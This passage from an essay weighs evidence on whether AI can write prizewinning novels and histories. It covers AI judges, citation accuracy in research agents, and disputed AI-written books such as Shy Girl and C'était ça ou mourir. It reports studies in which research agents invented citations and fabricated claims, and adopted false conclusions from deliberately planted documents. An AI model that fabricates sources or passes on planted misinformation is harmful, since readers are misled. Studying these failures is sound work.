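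Scores for overall quality are much weaker evidence of literary merit. NSTAgent's 100,000-word stories got about 9.2 out of 10 for writing quality, and the summary system's got about 9.0. The scale probably measures competence and leaves almost no room to separate a competent novel from a great one. If it measured literary merit, these scores would mean that cheap models already write near-perfect novels for at most a few dollars each. Neither study scored published novels the same way, so nobody can tell what a Pulitzer finalist would have scored.

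Human checks on these judges have been narrow. Ho and colleagues agreed with the AI editors' criticisms and scoring in 81% to 85% of the cases they sampled. That shows that most of the criticisms were reasonable, but not that the editors found the most important problems or that a story with fewer problems was worth reading.

Another concern is that AI judges simply prefer the kind of prose that models write. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the later stages of training make a model's writing more predictable but barely increase its preference for predictable writing when it judges. This is mildly reassuring, though the test used only stories under 220 words.

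Existing comparisons with human novels measure resemblance rather than quality. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that AI-written first chapters of about 10,000 words plausibly resembled human fiction in selected genres. A strikingly original novel might fail that test even though a typical genre novel would pass.

### Accuracy in long nonfiction

AI can also produce nonfiction at book length. Ten models wrote full-length works of fiction and nonfiction for *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), but the study's purpose was to test whether software could identify which model wrote each book. The best evidence on accuracy comes from shorter work, mainly the reports with citations that "deep research" agents write after searching the web.

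AI models and research agents invent some of their citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten models and agents from three companies. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses probably never existed, because they led nowhere and the Internet Archive had no copy. The worst rate, 13.3%, came from a Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent whose reports had scored among the best for quality. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%. At that rate, a history with 1,000 web citations would contain 35 false ones.

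Invented web addresses are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell below 1% for all three. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and a current system with a link checker should do at least as well. But a working link doesn't prove that the source supports the claim, and much of the evidence in a serious history comes from books and archives that have no web address.

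Errors can also enter when a system turns its research into prose. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes through research systems in which several agents pass information to one another. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the main agent, which coordinates the others. Most of the main agent's errors involved citations, but 31% were fabrications, which better searching alone would not fix.

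A historian also has to know which sources to distrust. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents that argued for false conclusions, and research agents sometimes adopted those conclusions in their reports. Models consistently recognised the documents as misleading when asked to check them directly, so the agents probably had the knowledge to reject them but didn't scrutinise them closely enough during a long task. Extra checks before and after the research reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

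The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage, and the reliability of the source. Until one does, judges would have to trace a sample of an AI book's claims by hand. They would also have to assess whether the AI had found a question worth a whole book, as the author of a prizewinning history usually has. These tests leave that out because they give the research agent its question.

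## What has happened to AI-written books since the bet?

Since the bet, whole books written with AI have reached paying readers, publishers and prize juries. Their reception is harder to interpret than a blind comparison, because in most cases someone hid the model's part or a person did much of the work. The clearest cases are those in which the writer says that a model produced most of the text.

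### Acknowledged AI fiction

Coral Hart, the pseudonym of a South African novelist, has published 371 titles since February 2025, many of them romances. That is more than four a week. Before then, Hart had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) describes how Hart works now:

1. **Plan.** Hart decides on the concept, the style, the characters and an outline of the chapters.
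2. **Draft.** The system writes the whole book in one sequence. When Hart started, it could write only a paragraph at a time, and each one usually took two or three prompts.
3. **Revise.** AI edits the draft for structure, then goes through it again for flat middles, dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes change colour.
4. **Proofread.** A person removes any remaining signs of AI and does some rewriting.

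Hart contributes substantially to these AI-generated books. Hart says that simply asking AI for a book gets you "a flaming dumpster fire of trash", but has a commercial reason to say so, having trained several hundred people in the method and being about to launch software for AI authors. Models can also write their own outlines, as the one inside NSTAgent did. But if Hart is right, much of a book's quality depends on the outline, which the AI would have to supply itself in the book task.

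Hart estimates that the books have sold more than a million copies and earned over $1 million so far in 2026. One reached Amazon's top 100. If all those sales were of the AI titles, each sold about 2,700 copies on average. "Readers don't read rubbish books; they return them," Hart argues. But Aftermath, a site critical of Hart, reported that most of the books listed under that name on the review site Goodreads have one or two stars.

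Neither figure is a good measure of quality. Hart uses market research to tailor most of the books to particular readers, so the sales show that the books meet a demand, not that they are distinguished. The ratings may be too harsh, because people who object to AI can give a book a low rating just for being made with it. Hart also publishes under more than ten other pen names, and books that nobody has connected to Hart would not be marked down for this reason.

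Other AI publishers have noticed the same effect. Elizabeth Ann West co-founded Future Fiction Press, which publishes only AI-generated novels and says so on their Amazon pages. "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," West told the *New York Times*, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. This fits the experiments in which people rated stories lower when they believed a machine had written them. It also means that an unknown number of AI novels are on sale without a label. Occasionally the text reveals that a model was used. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* describes a romance, *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, in which a love scene contains a model's note that it has rewritten the passage in another novelist's style.

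One acknowledged AI novel has beaten human competitors for a prize. *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*, a Japanese web novel, won the grand prize and the readers' choice award at the 2025 AlphaPolis Fantasy Novel Awards. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's list of prizes for writing that involved AI, reports that the novel's author said generative AI had produced a large majority of it. AlphaPolis then cancelled the print edition and a manga adaptation and changed its rules, though there is no confirmation that it formally revoked the two awards.

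That is a better result than Hart's sales, because both the organisers and the readers ranked the novel above its rivals. But those rivals were entries in a popular fantasy contest, probably a much weaker field than the one a Pulitzer jury considers. It is also unclear how much the author planned, selected and rewrote.

The judges would learn more from a book that a 2026 model wrote almost unaided, that its publisher labelled as AI-written, and that serious critics reviewed. Neither Hart's romances nor the AlphaPolis winner fits that description. Publishers don't rule out such a book in principle. Countercraft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* notes that more than a few books written partly or entirely by language models have been published with the AI use disclosed to both publisher and reader.

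### Disputed novels

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. The publisher Hachette released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition. In March 2026 the *New York Times* showed Hachette what it said was evidence that AI had written much of the book. Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies, as Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* reports. It was apparently the first commercial novel that a major publisher had withdrawn because of evidence of AI use, according to the *Times* report quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*.

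Pangram rated the manuscript 78% machine-generated, according to Mugglehead's *Major publisher Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl over AI allegations*. Hachette said it pulled the novel after its own "thorough and lengthy" review. Ballard denies using AI to write the novel. According to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), she says that a friend who edited the book used generative AI without telling her, and that she is taking legal action.

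Ballard and her accusers agree that somebody used AI on the text, but disagree about who did it and how much. A high detector score can't settle that, since an editor who ran every chapter through a model might produce one too. If Ballard's account is right, AI reworked the prose of *Shy Girl*, but a human came up with the plot and wrote the first draft.

The case does show that a large commercial publisher can acquire a book already suspected of AI use. People had been accusing *Shy Girl* of AI use for about six months before Hachette acquired it, according to Shush's *Shy Girl is a window to the future*. Either nobody at Hachette knew about the accusations, or the company believed in the book anyway.

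Publishers have since become warier, and a writer can now lose a contract over unproven allegations. In the summer of 2026, the debut novelist Jerry Falade lost a $2 million deal after allegations of AI use, according to OECD's *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026). Falade denied the allegations and alleged racial bias. The agent and publishers withdrew because they could not verify where the manuscript had come from, which does not show that a model wrote it.

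The disputed novel with the most literary recognition is *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") by Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer. It follows a Haitian refugee to Quebec, and Orélien has said it draws on his departure from Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. In early September 2026 it won the Prix du Roman Fnac, a French prize for novels. The Académie Goncourt also included it on the 16-novel first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award.

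An anonymous account on X then alleged that Pangram had found excerpts of the novel to be almost entirely AI-written. On 25 September the Académie removed the book from its list. It cited accusations of AI use and plagiarism, and said it wanted to honour literature "written by women and men", according to Noovo Info's *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection* (2026). Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reported that the Académie thought the novel was in all likelihood "very largely" the product of AI.

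Philippe Claudel, the Académie's president, defended the decision in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) by saying that all the detectors agreed. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if they were independent, because detectors look for similar patterns and could make the same mistake. Pangram's maker said he had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but accepted that a statistical analysis leaves some uncertainty.

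Orélien denies that AI generated any sentence of the novel. He says he began it in 2017, finished a first draft in 2019 and used AI only for research. He called the accusations "cruel" and said they had put his humanity in question. He admitted to plagiarism in some of his early work after journalists found paragraphs nearly identical to passages in other books and news reports. That earlier plagiarism damages his credibility, but it is not evidence that he used AI to write this novel.

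The dates of Orélien's drafts could have cleared him, or come close to it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a file from 2019 containing most of the finished prose would be strong evidence that he had written the book without it. Orélien and his Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, began to assemble a record of how he had written the book. Glorieux (2026) reported in *Allégations d'IA* that he stopped in October, and that Boréal said it respected his decision but would have preferred definitive answers.

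Boréal then commissioned an outside analysis of successive versions of the manuscript. On 21 October it announced that metadata in some of the documents indicated that AI had played a part in the writing, and it cut ties with Orélien and cancelled a reprint. According to MTL Blog's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026), Boréal also said that it did not know how much AI he had used and probably never would. The finding makes it unlikely that he wrote the novel without any AI, but it doesn't show whether a model drafted the text, polished it or only supplied some research that ended up in the files.

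Kalache (2026) defends Orélien in a *Monde du livre* article published before Boréal's announcement, arguing that literary institutions used Orélien to protect their own authority and that people are too quick to suspect Black intellectuals of fraud. The second charge deserves an answer even if Orélien did use AI, because prize organizers who run a detector only on writers they already doubt will mostly catch those writers.

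For the bet, *C'était ça ou mourir* is the most intriguing of these books. Boréal said it chose the novel because the book "moved us deeply", before it had won any prize or reached a bestseller list. If a model wrote most of the sentences, AI prose has impressed experienced literary readers over a whole novel, which no controlled test has shown. But even then, the story came from a man who had left Haiti himself, and nobody knows how many drafts he commissioned, rejected or rewrote. Without a record of that work, Brundage could not use the book as proof.

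### Limited use and literary prizes

The Académie Goncourt later gave the 2026 prize to Philippe Jaenada for *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*. The next day, Jaenada told the radio station France Inter that he had used ChatGPT three times while writing it, according to Entangled Text's *Prix Goncourt winner Philippe Jaenada admits he used ChatGPT* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in making such use look normal. If the account is accurate, the Académie's two decisions are still consistent, because a novel whose author consulted ChatGPT three times is far from being "very largely" a machine's.

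A precedent in Japan came before the bet, when Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize in January 2024 for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Kudan first guessed that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, later put it at about one page out of 143, where an AI in the story answers questions, and kept the prize. Novels like Kudan's and Jaenada's are AI-assisted at most, so they don't support Brundage's side of the bet.

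Short-story prizes have had the same trouble. Dancey-Downs recounts in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that the Commonwealth Foundation investigated Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", said it was satisfied that he had not used AI, and named him the overall winner of its 2026 prize. The Caine Prize opened a review of its 2026 winner, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who also denies using AI. It had announced no finding by late October.

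By contrast, the Prix Pascal, a new French award, is for unpublished fiction in French "co-written with an artificial intelligence". Three technology entrepreneurs launched it on 21 October 2026, and anyone can enter without a publisher. At its launch the prize had no jury and no announced prize money, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books 'written with AI'* (2026). Entries closed on 30 November, and the organisers plan to name a winner in mid-December.

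Entrants must submit their prompts and describe their process. Dancey-Downs, who dislikes the idea, points out that this reverses the usual burden of proof, since the writer now has to show that a machine did the work. The judges of the bet would need much the same record, and the winning entry could be the first prizewinning novel whose writing process outsiders can reconstruct. However, the prize won't show whether AI can match the best human novelists, because every entry involves AI. Co-writing also allows far more human help than the book task does.

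### Nonfiction

AI-generated nonfiction is common at the bottom of the market. Dancey-Downs writes that Amazon is "awash" with books generated entirely by AI, including self-help titles. The few nonfiction books that have attracted serious attention involved much more human work.

The most interesting case is *Hypnocracy*, a short philosophical book about how Donald Trump, Elon Musk and digital media shape people's sense of reality. It appeared in Italy around the start of 2025 under the name of Jianwei Xun, supposedly a philosopher from Hong Kong. Newspapers in several countries discussed Xun's ideas. In April 2025 the Italian magazine *L'Espresso* revealed that Xun did not exist. Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher and publisher credited as the book's translator, had created it with the help of Claude and ChatGPT.

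*Hypnocracy* was in effect an accidental blind test, and people who thought they were reading a human philosopher took its argument seriously. But a human philosopher, Colamedici, was substantially involved, whoever wrote the individual sentences. By his own account, he developed the ideas in a long dialogue with the models and did not simply ask them for a book. He also invented the supposed author and published the book himself.

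A theoretical essay also suits a model because it can succeed with few facts that anyone would check. Textbooks are easier to check. The website Retraction Watch checked 18 of the 46 citations in *Mastering Machine Learning*, a textbook that the academic publisher Springer Nature released in 2025, and found that about two-thirds of those either did not exist or contained substantial errors. Springer Nature then said it would retract the book.

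Language models are known to invent references, but invented references don't prove that a model wrote the text. The error rate is far higher than those Rao and colleagues found for research agents' web addresses. The two measures differ because the first includes serious mistakes in citations of real works, but a model that cites from memory could easily do worse than one that searches the web. The case also shows that publication by a reputable publisher doesn't guarantee that anybody has checked the sources.

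Memoir avoids the citation problem, but it draws on the author's own experience, which a model working alone would not have. Luke Stoffel's memoir *How to Win One Million Dollars and $#!T Glitter!* won a silver medal in 2026 from the Independent Book Publishers Association, an American trade body, in a category for neurodivergent communities. Stoffel used ChatGPT for grammar and to help structure the book, and disclosed this in both the book and the award submission, according to Yu. The association's guidelines did not prohibit it.

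Jamie Metzl, who writes thrillers and nonfiction about the future, described working with GPT-5 as a named co-author in an interview with The Creative Penn, a podcast for writers. Such a credit doesn't show how the work was divided, since a co-author might have written nine chapters out of ten or only commented on them.

None of these is a work of reporting or archival history, like the books by Goldstone and Lepore that won Pulitzers in 2026. Reporting leaves witnesses who can help establish authorship. The families in a book about homelessness can confirm that a journalist spent months with them, regardless of how an AI detector classifies the prose. A history drawn from digitised archives has no such witnesses. A model could do most of the research, and a human historian would have no obvious way to prove they had done it themselves. This kind of history is therefore the most likely way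 for an AI to complete the nonfiction half of the task, and the kind of book for which the judges would most need a log of the work.
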